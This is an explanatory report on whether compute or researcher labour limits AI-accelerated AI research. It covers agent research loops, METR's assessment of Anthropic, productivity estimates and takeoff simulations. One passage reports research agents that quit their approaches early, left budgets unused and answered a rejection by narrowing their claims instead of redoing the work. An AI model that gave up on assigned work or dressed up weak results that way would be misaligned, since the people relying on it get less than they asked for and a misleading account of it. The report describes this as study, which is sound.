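Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, built a loop called autoresearch, in which an agent changes a small model's training code, tests the change and decides what to try next. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. These improvements also cut the training time of a model with twice as many layers from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). Tobias Lütke, who runs the software company Shopify, tried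 the loop overnight on another model and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments.

These loops turn compute into improvements with very little human work, at least when one quick measurement can judge each attempt. They don't show how the number of improvements depends on compute, because nobody ran the same loop with less of it. The first 350 of Karpathy's experiments might have found most of the gains. Critics called the loop a rediscovery of AutoML, older software that searches for better model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that his agent is far more powerful because it can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. Running both methods with the same compute would show how much the agent's reasoning adds.

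Karpathy expects AI companies to run swarms of agents that tune small models and then test the most promising ideas on progressively larger models. That works only if results on small models predict results on large ones well.

### Research questions without a score

Much research begins without a metric to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on such work with "shadow evaluations". An agent gets the central question of an unpublished paper, so it can't look up the findings. The paper's own authors, who have spent months on the same question, grade the agent's answer. The study used two papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data.

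Claude Opus 4.8 agents had six days for each question, $3,000 in credits to run the model, and GPUs for experiments. The papers' authors had helped set these budgets, which they thought sufficient. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments and found the writing hard to follow.

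Both agents left more than half of their credits unspent. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other gave up on all six of its approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days arguing in a paper that no such method would work. When their own AI reviewer rejected a draft, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again.

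Kirgis and colleagues also gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. It used most of the money to try out ideas and had little left to test the best one properly. A larger budget might therefore have improved its experiments, though its paper also lacked a new idea. More money probably wouldn't have helped Opus 4.8, which didn't use the budget it had.

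Trial runs without reasoning produced much worse papers, so *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tentatively concludes that more reasoning within each step might help, but more time or resources wouldn't. No run had a larger budget, so the conclusion about resources is a judgement. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The sample was only two questions, and developers have since released stronger models. The unspent credits are better evidence about the agents of mid-2026 than about how research scales with compute in general.

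### Retraining models without past innovations

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested existing innovations by changing parts of a small language model back to older versions and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same quality. Most innovations each made training less than twice as efficient. Together they made it 7.9 times as efficient as training an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, evidently because the benefits of some innovations overlap. A company therefore can't expect to multiply the gains from improvements that a hundred AI agents find separately.

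An earlier estimate put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to scale. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the models got better. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 training runs gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to early transformers. The revised study accounts for a total gain of 3,360-fold, about half as much as the first version did.

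Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the extension covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for much of the progress.

If they are right about scale, measured efficiency can rise without any new ideas. They calculate that a developer who trains the same modern transformer design with more compute each year would measure a 63% annual efficiency gain relative to the LSTM, but no gain relative to an ordinary transformer.

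Scale also affects which ideas researchers can find. Suppose a new design needs twice as much compute as the old one at 10¹⁷ FLOP, the same amount at 10²⁰ and a quarter as much at 10²⁶. A researcher who tests it only at 10¹⁷ FLOP will reject it. One who tests it at 10¹⁷, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ may notice that the extra compute it needs falls from 100% to 59% to 26%, and guess that it will eventually need less compute than the old one. But small experiments can't find a gain that appears only in large models. Epoch AI suggests that training models on human feedback, or to reason at length, would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

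AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would be limited to ideas whose value they could detect or predict using models small enough to train on those chips. Adding researchers could improve the predictions, but couldn't reveal an effect that appears only in larger models.

### How much compute past innovations needed

The transformer shows that a small test can reveal the benefit of an innovation even when that benefit grows with scale. Barnett estimates that training all the models for the original transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. One H100 running at 30% of its peak speed could do that in about 37 hours, slightly less than the budget in *TasteVal*.

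Of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue, nine needed almost no FLOP, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Some of these nine still needed many chips for a short time. Researchers could have developed about half of the 36 with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100s. Among the innovations that took significant compute, the amount rose about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power that a dollar buys rose only about 1.3-fold. If the growth in compute continues, the median innovation in this group will take 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028.

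Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate how much compute researchers used. They may still overstate how much researchers needed, because with chips in short supply, researchers would probably run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner. The catalogue can't show how much progress they would lose by doing so, because it doesn't include cases where researchers' compute was cut.

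### Randomised trials of compute

Ho and Whitfill propose assigning compute budgets to researchers at random and measuring how much they innovate. They also want experiments on how much software progress comes from better data, and on how well algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues have done part of the work on this last question, but only with very small models.

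Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial that varies researchers' compute. METR's randomised trial of software developers varied their access to AI tools, not their compute. In September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* still listed a trial with random amounts of both labour and compute as ideal new data, but called it expensive and suggested using AI agents in place of human teams. Asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still. Their answers would be guesses, but they would concern the research that matters most.

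A trial with AI agents and small models would be affordable. Twenty runs at each of four experiment budgets ($100, $400, $1,600 and $6,400) would cost at most $170,000, plus the cost of the agents' own inference. For comparison, METR assumes a salary of $300,000 for a junior AI researcher. The trial could measure how soon agents run out of useful experiments and, if it used more agents, how much their work overlaps.

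The NanoGPT record would be a poor guide to whether labour can replace experiments at the frontier, because one attempt at it uses only about 0.2 H100-hours. Retesting the web-text filter from the opening example with a fiftieth of the flagship's compute would use about 1.9 million H100-hours, roughly ten million times as much. When experiments cost almost nothing, good ideas are the scarce input, but a company that pays millions of dollars for each test may have more ideas than it can try. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing innovations at the largest scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

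## Records and interviews from inside AI companies

AI companies test ideas at full scale and know how much compute and labour each test used, but they publish little of this information. The most useful records come from Anthropic. It disclosed some of its spending while preparing to sell shares to the public, and it let METR examine internal data between August and October 2026.

### Where the compute goes

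Epoch AI estimated that experiments took most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. AI agents could do little research on their own at the time, so running them probably took only a small part of that compute.

Anthropic's filing gives newer figures but divides the compute differently. The table uses the breakdown in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
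| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

At least two thirds of the 2026 total went to training, research and internal use, up from about half in 2025. Over the same period, Anthropic didn't have enough compute to meet customer demand. Every chip it kept for research therefore meant lost sales, which suggests that its managers consider research compute very valuable.

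Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides the $5.93 billion between experiments, final training runs and its own agents, but it is possible to estimate a rough upper limit on the cost of the final runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of that year's Claude models with under 10²⁶ operations. At 2024 prices, when 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP cost roughly $30 million, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $230 million, or 4% of the $5.93 billion. Five such runs would take about a fifth of the total. The calculation leaves out unreleased models, which may have been much larger. Still, it suggests that Anthropic, like OpenAI in 2024, uses most of its R&D compute for work other than the final runs of the models it sells.

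Running agents is a growing part of the rest. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Chan and colleagues' much higher estimate of 20 million AI researchers is for future systems running on all of OpenAI's inference chips.

Anthropic also used its internal messages and documents to score its R&D work on Epoch AI's automation scale. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from about 1% in late winter. Leading meant that Claude could do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work, but it ran none of it without people. These scores don't measure how much faster the work goes.

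In a sample week in July, Anthropic used 6% of its AI R&D compute for safety work. For R&D that AI systems carried out themselves, the share was 12%. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* explains that Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it served safety and capability equally, so the true shares may be higher. To calculate the second share, Anthropic must know how much compute its AI-run research uses, but it hasn't published the amount. That amount would be more useful here than either percentage.

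Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April, that value exceeded the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding stock compensation. Internal use is growing so fast that a breakdown of compute for the first half of the year is probably already out of date.

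### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after 11 weeks of access to the company. METR staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, the compute used for each kind of training, employee surveys, and the company's spending on its own agents. They also held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff.

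The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence they saw, most of the METR staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

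METR is confident that Anthropic did not achieve this speedup by increasing training compute faster than before. If so, software progress must have sped up by more than overall progress did. Tadepalli attributed about 54% of the past growth in METR's time horizons to training compute. Suppose the same share applied to Anthropic's index before October 2025, and training compute has kept contributing at its old rate. Software would then have to improve about three times as fast as before to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast.

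METR attributes most of the acceleration in October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounted for 80% of the extra pace, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, and using AI would have made it about 1.6 times as fast as that. Most of this help came from AI assisting people, but METR saw some signs that research done entirely by AI would soon matter more.

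METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, data, training compute or experiment compute would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is the most direct evidence so far about whether a shortage of experiments is holding a leading company back, and it favours the view that progress will keep accelerating. But it concerns Anthropic, which is adding chips very quickly. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company has signed contracts for roughly $800 billion of further computing capacity. A company whose compute is growing severalfold a year could have no bottleneck now but hit one soon after that growth stops. METR's view of the bottlenecks also changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it has little confidence in its current view.

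### What outsiders can't check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusion about experiment compute but not the reasons for it.

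Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR worries about. That concern is reasonable for a specific training method but less convincing for a simple ratio, such as the growth of experiment compute relative to training compute. Publishing that ratio would help researchers learn a lot about bottlenecks while revealing little about methods to competitors.

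According to a German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledges that even with full access, much of the redacted material allowed several plausible interpretations, and its own team disagreed about them. Anthropic turned down a small number of requests for data. METR also relied a good deal on two Anthropic researchers to collect and analyse data and give feedback. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to models and free use of them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It also criticised Anthropic in a companion report, concluding that the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes.

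The estimated acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR notes that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025. If the normal rate was 25% higher than the one METR measured, the acceleration falls from 1.9-fold to 1.5-fold. But some growth rates rose further just before the assessment ended, so an average since October 2025 may understate the current rate.

A more basic problem is that the index consists mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to check. Companies can train models on such tasks, so scores could improve twice as fast while other abilities improved no faster than before. Research depends heavily on those other abilities. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose goals. METR points out that the index has also sometimes understated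 growth in real-world effects, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

### How compute can matter without causing the acceleration

Kaplan wrote in the same December post that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in models' capabilities, and he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These two statements and METR's finding on training compute are about different things, so they don't contradict each other.

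METR found that progress became faster. If training compute triples every year, it contributes a lot to progress, but by the same amount each year, so it can't explain the speedup. To explain it, training compute would have to start growing more than threefold a year.

Kaplan was describing the source of the gains when he talked about algorithms, and how developers find better algorithms when he talked about compute as a resource. In the web-text filter example, the experiments used compute, but the benefit of the winning filter would appear in the records as algorithmic progress. More experiment compute can therefore raise *A* even if the final training run stays the same size.

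Some of the acceleration may have come from running more experiments, rather than from having more or better AI researchers. METR's published finding doesn't rule this out. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If final training runs took only a small part of that, experiment compute probably rose several-fold too. But this could have contributed to the acceleration only if experiment compute grew faster than in earlier years. OpenAI's total compute spending had been growing 3.7-fold a year, so fivefold growth would be somewhat fast by comparison, but nobody has published Anthropic's earlier growth rate.

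OpenAI's records are similarly ambiguous. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, published measurements of how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-5.2 was little better on this measure than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Pretraining then improved a great deal between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. A METR researcher, commenting in a personal capacity, thinks that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration. The measurements alone can't confirm this, because a model may also predict text better after a larger training run. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI accepts that its sample of test text was small.

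### Reasoning models as a rival explanation

AI progress had already sped up once, before AI systems did much research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. A doubling of pace therefore doesn't by itself show that AI is speeding up its own development.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines whether AI progress has sped up, and why. It fits eight curves to each of four measures of capability, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It then tests how well each curve, fitted only to earlier data, predicts the following six months. Three of the measures show strong evidence of acceleration: the capability index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score. A pair of straight lines describes these three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning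 models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Reasoning models started higher, and their scores have risen two to three times as fast.

Two other changes came at about the same time. Developers spent much more on reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, and they let finished models use more compute on each question. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these three changes. Several accelerating curves also fit nearly as well as the pair of lines, so the speed-up may have been gradual.

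The fourth measure, a test of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so it is a poor test of what agents can do with a large budget. But its problems are less like the tasks that companies train on. The other three measures have the same weakness as Anthropic's index, because they are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could easily have gone undetected.

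The forum post *METR Time Horizons* adds a reason to expect the acceleration to be temporary. Its author calculates that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of companies' compute. A company that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold by using 9% more training compute in total. Once reinforcement learning takes up half of the training compute, the same tenfold increase requires 5.5 times as much in total.

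Reasoning models look like a good explanation of the speed-up in 2024 but a weaker one for the acceleration at Anthropic in 2026. METR's baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, includes much of the period in which these models spread, so their arrival should already have raised the rate before October 2025. METR also saw figures for reinforcement learning when it concluded that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible for the acceleration. Reasoning models may still have contributed indirectly, since a model that reasons at length is also a better research assistant.

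### What staff report

Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from informal polls on Slack and from interviews.

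It isn't clear what 12 times as productive means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition, in response to an earlier self-reported figure of 4. Under this definition, a fourfold speed-up means Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI systems or to give them up and have technical staff who did everything, including meetings, four times as fast. The author considers a speed-up that large very unlikely for the models of the time. People asked about their productivity may instead think of the tasks they give to AI, or of everything extra they now produce, useful or not.

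A literal twelvefold speed-up is also hard to reconcile with METR's measurements. Ryan Greenblatt, whose work Redwood Research publishes, has suggested that the speed of AI research is roughly proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By that formula, 12 times the labour with the same compute would make progress 3.9 times as fast, which is above the threefold speed-up that METR treats as the high end. Either the staff overestimate the speed-up or labour matters less than Greenblatt's formula implies. If 12 times the labour only doubled the speed of progress, each doubling of labour would increase that speed by about 21%.

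In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the sample size, the questions and Anthropic's framing of its staff survey, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

METR's scepticism comes partly from its own trial. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in 2025 on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks with AI took 19% longer. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of almost 40%.

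The result is weak evidence about current tools, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7. The gap between what they felt and what was measured may persist, although people with more practice might judge more accurately.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and more developers, starting in August 2025. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who refused are probably the people AI helps most, so their absence makes the measured benefit too small. METR (2026) concluded that the new data were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect on productivity. The refusals suggest that developers now value the tools highly, but developers in the first trial also valued them and still worked more slowly with them.

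### What the amount of code implies

Counting code avoids asking people how productive they feel. Kwa, writing for METR but giving only his own view, tried to estimate what the eightfold rise in merged code per Anthropic engineer implies for research. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In the Cobb-Douglas version of his model, research output per person is proportional to the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code would make a researcher 2.8 times as productive.

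The productivity gain hardly depends on how well code and other work substitute for each other. With an elasticity of 0.5 between them, researchers would move most of their time away from coding, because the other work would limit their output. They would have to code 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code in the time left, and the time they freed would make them 2.75 times as productive. With an elasticity of 2, they would spend most of their time coding, at 4.8 times the old speed, and be 2.9 times as productive.

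Kwa acknowledges that this precision is a mathematical accident. The effect of the elasticity nearly cancels out when code rises by a factor of about 7.4, and 8 is close to that. According to Anthropic's amended filing, code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Putting 45 into Kwa's formula gives a much wider range.

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Productivity if code rose 8-fold | Productivity if code rose 45-fold |
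| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.7 times | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 2.8 times | 6.7 times |
| 2 | 2.9 times | 12 times |

The highest figure happens to match what staff reported. But the lowest would require engineers to write code about 550 times as fast as before, which suggests that much of the new code isn't comparable with the old. The jump from 8 to 45 within a quarter may also reflect a change in how Anthropic counts.

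Kwa himself lists ways that lines of code could overstate productivity. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold. He then adjusts for AI helping more with low-stakes code than with important code, and estimates that productivity roughly doubled. Engineers may also use AI to build things of small value that they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for viewing the connections between tasks in a project.

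Kwa uses Greenblatt's formula, with compute held fixed, to convert his 2.8-fold gain per researcher into an overall speed-up of 1.8. That is close to the 1.6 that METR's measurements would imply if AI caused 80% of the acceleration. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI's effect on its overall pace was "well short of" a doubling, and mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. By September, according to thezvi, its estimate was at least 1.5.

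These estimates come from different data, so their rough agreement is some evidence that AI had made Anthropic about 1.5 to 2 times as fast by the autumn of 2026. But Kwa's figure depends on Greenblatt's guess about how much compute matters, which such records would ideally help measure.

### A thousand times the labour on the same chips

Anthropic's internal use of Claude is the closest example in these records of a large increase in labour alone. If the 250-fold rise was steady, use doubled about once a month, and by September it would have been worth around thirty times the payroll it had matched in April. If a dollar of Claude at list price counts as a dollar of salary, Anthropic's total labour rose about thirtyfold from January to September.

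Two of the explanations of OpenAI's past growth imply different effects from a thirtyfold rise in labour, which is about five doublings. If researchers had produced all the progress, each doubling would speed it up by 57%, so progress should have become nine times as fast. If compute had a weight of two thirds, each doubling would speed it up by 12%, so progress should have become 1.7 times as fast. METR's estimate of about 2 fits the second explanation much better.

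But a dollar of Claude is probably worth much less than a dollar of salary, because Anthropic has strong reasons to try its models on everything and thousands of agents may repeat one another's work. If labour has instead risen 2.8-fold, as Kwa's calculation suggests, the first explanation implies a speed-up of 2.0 and the second 1.2. In that case, METR's estimate fits the first explanation better. The timing adds more doubt, because research done in September may not affect a finished model until months later. Without a good measure of how much useful labour AI supplies, the same records support opposite conclusions about compute.

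Anthropic was also adding chips throughout, so its labour and compute grew together, as OpenAI's had. Even if its compute had stayed fixed, a 2.8-fold increase in labour would be too small to reveal a ceiling. With equal weights and a fixed number of experiments, it raises research effort 1.6-fold if σ is 0.71 and 1.7-fold if σ is 1, a difference far smaller than the error in any of these measurements. A thousandfold increase in labour on the same chips would clearly distinguish the two values, but these records show no increase close to that size.

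## Simulations: what forecasts assume and how they compare with events

A simulation combines separate estimates in one set of equations and calculates the results year by year. It can show which estimate affects the result most, but it adds no new evidence. Two simulations may agree because they share inputs. For example, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) and Forethought's earlier paper both draw heavily on Erdil and colleagues' estimates of the returns to research.

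### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy built on Cotra's biological anchors. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He assumed that training AI that could do all the tasks would take about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that training AI that could do 20% of them would take 10,000 times less.

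The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software quality, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent. Davidson expected human effort alone to increase this product by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, slowing to 0.4 once the largest run could no longer take a rising share of the world's AI chips. At an average of 0.5 a year, the four orders of magnitude would take eight years.

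The full model replaces this average with three constant-elasticity formulas, for the economy, hardware research and software research. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists their inputs as capital, labour and effective compute. Larger training runs let AI do more kinds of research task, and more chips let it do more of each. Modelling human investment in more detail lengthens the transition to about twelve years, and adding AI's own contribution then shortens it to five. When Davidson drew the uncertain parameters at random, the median transition took about three years, and 80% of the results were between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

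In the model's code, making the hardest tasks harder to automate can, oddly, start the investment boom earlier. The code calculates the compute needed for every level of automation from two numbers, the requirement for full automation and the gap between 20% and 100% automation. With Davidson's best guesses, automating 5% of tasks takes 3.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If a user raises the requirement for full automation a thousandfold but leaves the 20% requirement unchanged, the code lowers the 5% requirement to about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Investors in the model start spending heavily when AI can do 6% of tasks, so the boom begins about two and a half years earlier.

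Davidson concluded that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower transition means full automation arrives earlier. This is true if a user changes one input and holds the others fixed. But whatever slows the transition may also discourage investment or make AI harder to use in research, and full automation would then arrive later. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* finds Davidson's view mostly compatible with a more cautious one, but forecasts a smaller effect from AI's help with its own development.

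### An economy that invests in AI

Epoch AI's *GATE* models the whole economy. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, other capital, and research on hardware and software. Training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and inference compute determines how many "digital workers" are available to do them. As AI takes over more tasks, output rises and the planner can invest more in AI.

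Compute therefore affects research largely by making the economy richer, which lets it pay for more research. This loop is much slower than one in which a company's AI agents improve the software they run on. The model also makes it expensive to expand chip production quickly, so a planner who wants a hundred times as many chips can't have them next year.

In the basic version of *GATE*, the planner knows exactly how much compute each level of automation requires. Users can make the planner uncertain, which tends to reduce investment, or make it undervalue research that benefits others. Even with these changes, *GATE* calculates the best investment for society under the chosen assumptions, which may differ greatly from what companies invest. It leaves out data, and it assumes that an algorithmic improvement is worth the same at every scale, contrary to what Gundlach and colleagues found.

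### What happens after full automation

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when AI can do all AI research. A company replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which raises its research labour 900-fold. Its stock of chips then stays fixed. A Cobb-Douglas formula gives labour and experiments equal weights, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25.

In this formula, 900 times the labour makes software progress only 15 times as fast. Using 30 times as many researchers contributes a factor of 2.8, since they duplicate some of each other's work, and thinking 30 times as fast contributes 5.5. Surveys of AI researchers imply speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden use a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, because they expect weaker AI systems to have already found many of the easy improvements.

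Their median r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It isn't directly comparable with λ/β, which would be 2.4 here, because they multiply λ/β by the weight of labour to keep 1 as the threshold for acceleration when the number of experiments is fixed. They started from 1.4 for image recognition, raised it to 4 for gains missing from the data, and then lowered it to 1.2 for fixed chips and worsening returns. Each of these adjustments is large enough to change the conclusion, although together they nearly cancel.

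The random draws give about a 60% chance that software alone compresses at least three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it compresses at least ten. A "year of progress" is the amount that chips and software together recently produced in a year, equivalent in the model to eight doublings of software. With every input at its median, the equations give about 4.3 years of progress in the first year. The next table shows the results of changing one input at a time.

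| Input | Progress in the first year at its lowest value | Progress at its highest value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r (0.4 to 3.6) | 1.0 years | almost 11 years |
| Initial speed-up (2 to 32) | 1.1 years | 6.5 years |
| Distance to the limit of software (6 to 16 years of progress) | 3.3 years | 5.1 years |
| λ times the weight of labour (0.15 to 0.6) | 4.2 years | 4.4 years |

The returns to research and the initial speed-up matter most. At the median values, the feedback loop adds little acceleration. If software kept improving at eight times its old pace, the first year would bring four years of progress, compared with 4.3 with the loop. The loop mainly supplies the extra labour needed to keep up as ideas become harder to find.

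Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which companies must train each new model from scratch and one in which AI takes over research gradually. Neither change affected their general conclusion, but they had little confidence in the exact numbers.

### Limits to software improvement

The model needs a limit because an r above 1 would otherwise lead to infinite growth. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, so progress begins to slow long before software approaches its limit.

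They estimate the distance in two steps. First, they compare a person's lifetime of learning, which takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, with the first AI able to automate research, which they assume will take 10²⁸ FLOP to train. That leaves room for a 10,000-fold improvement in training efficiency, with a range of 100-fold to 1,000,000-fold. Second, they list ways a program could learn more efficiently than a person.

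| Source of improvement over human learning | Possible gain |
| --- | --- |
| Much more experience than fits into a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Learning only what is relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best features of different people's brains | 3 to 10 times |
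| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct sharing of information between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying these gives a further 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 in case some gains overlap, which makes the total distance 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

Overlap is a serious concern, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments showed for past innovations. The comparison with a human lifetime also leaves out what evolution contributed before birth. If AI developers have to reproduce some equivalent of that contribution, human learning is harder to match than 10²⁴ FLOP suggests. The largest training efficiency gain that Davidson and Houlden cite for a language model is a factor of 100 over three years, for GPT-2. Still, the limit has a modest effect on the first year, so even a large error in the limit would not change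 the forecast for that year much.

### Experiments multiplied by taste

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, begins its model with an "automated coder". A company has an automated coder if it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the original version of the model, the forecasters used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute such a system needs.

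The model then multiplies the number of experiments the company can run by its skill at choosing them, called research taste. The company uses its chips to run AI coders and experiments, and to train models with better taste. AI taste rises as a power of effective compute. At first AI replaces only the researchers with the worst taste, so the company's average taste improves slowly, but it improves faster once everyone relies on AI.

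If the chips and the number of experiments are fixed and taste rises in proportion to A^k, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(k−β), and progress accelerates when k is above β. Better taste always makes the experiments more useful, so fixing their number doesn't create a ceiling. In Epoch AI's model with a low σ, by contrast, extra thinking eventually stops helping.

The original results depend strongly on whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less additional effective compute than the last. In a research note published by METR, Thomas Kwa says that this assumption could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. A commenter replying to titotal, a critic of the AI 2027 forecasts, found that assuming every doubling takes the same amount of compute moved it to 2042. If each doubling takes 10% less than the last, sixteen doublings take about as much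 compute as eight would without the reduction. Past time horizons can't reliably show whether a reduction of this size will continue.

The AI Futures Project has since revised the model. Its delayed update for the second quarter of 2026 reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence in them.

Kwa built his own model with eight parameters instead of 33, and it forecasts that AI will do 99% of AI research around 2032. The model doesn't separate taste from coding and isn't meant to describe what happens after AI surpasses human researchers. By Amdahl's law, automating 99% of the work multiplies research labour by 100. With equal weights, λ at 0.6 and no change in the number of experiments, that makes software progress only four times as fast.

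### Fixed and growing stocks of chips

The models make quite different assumptions about compute. "Adjustable" in the table means that users can choose the value.

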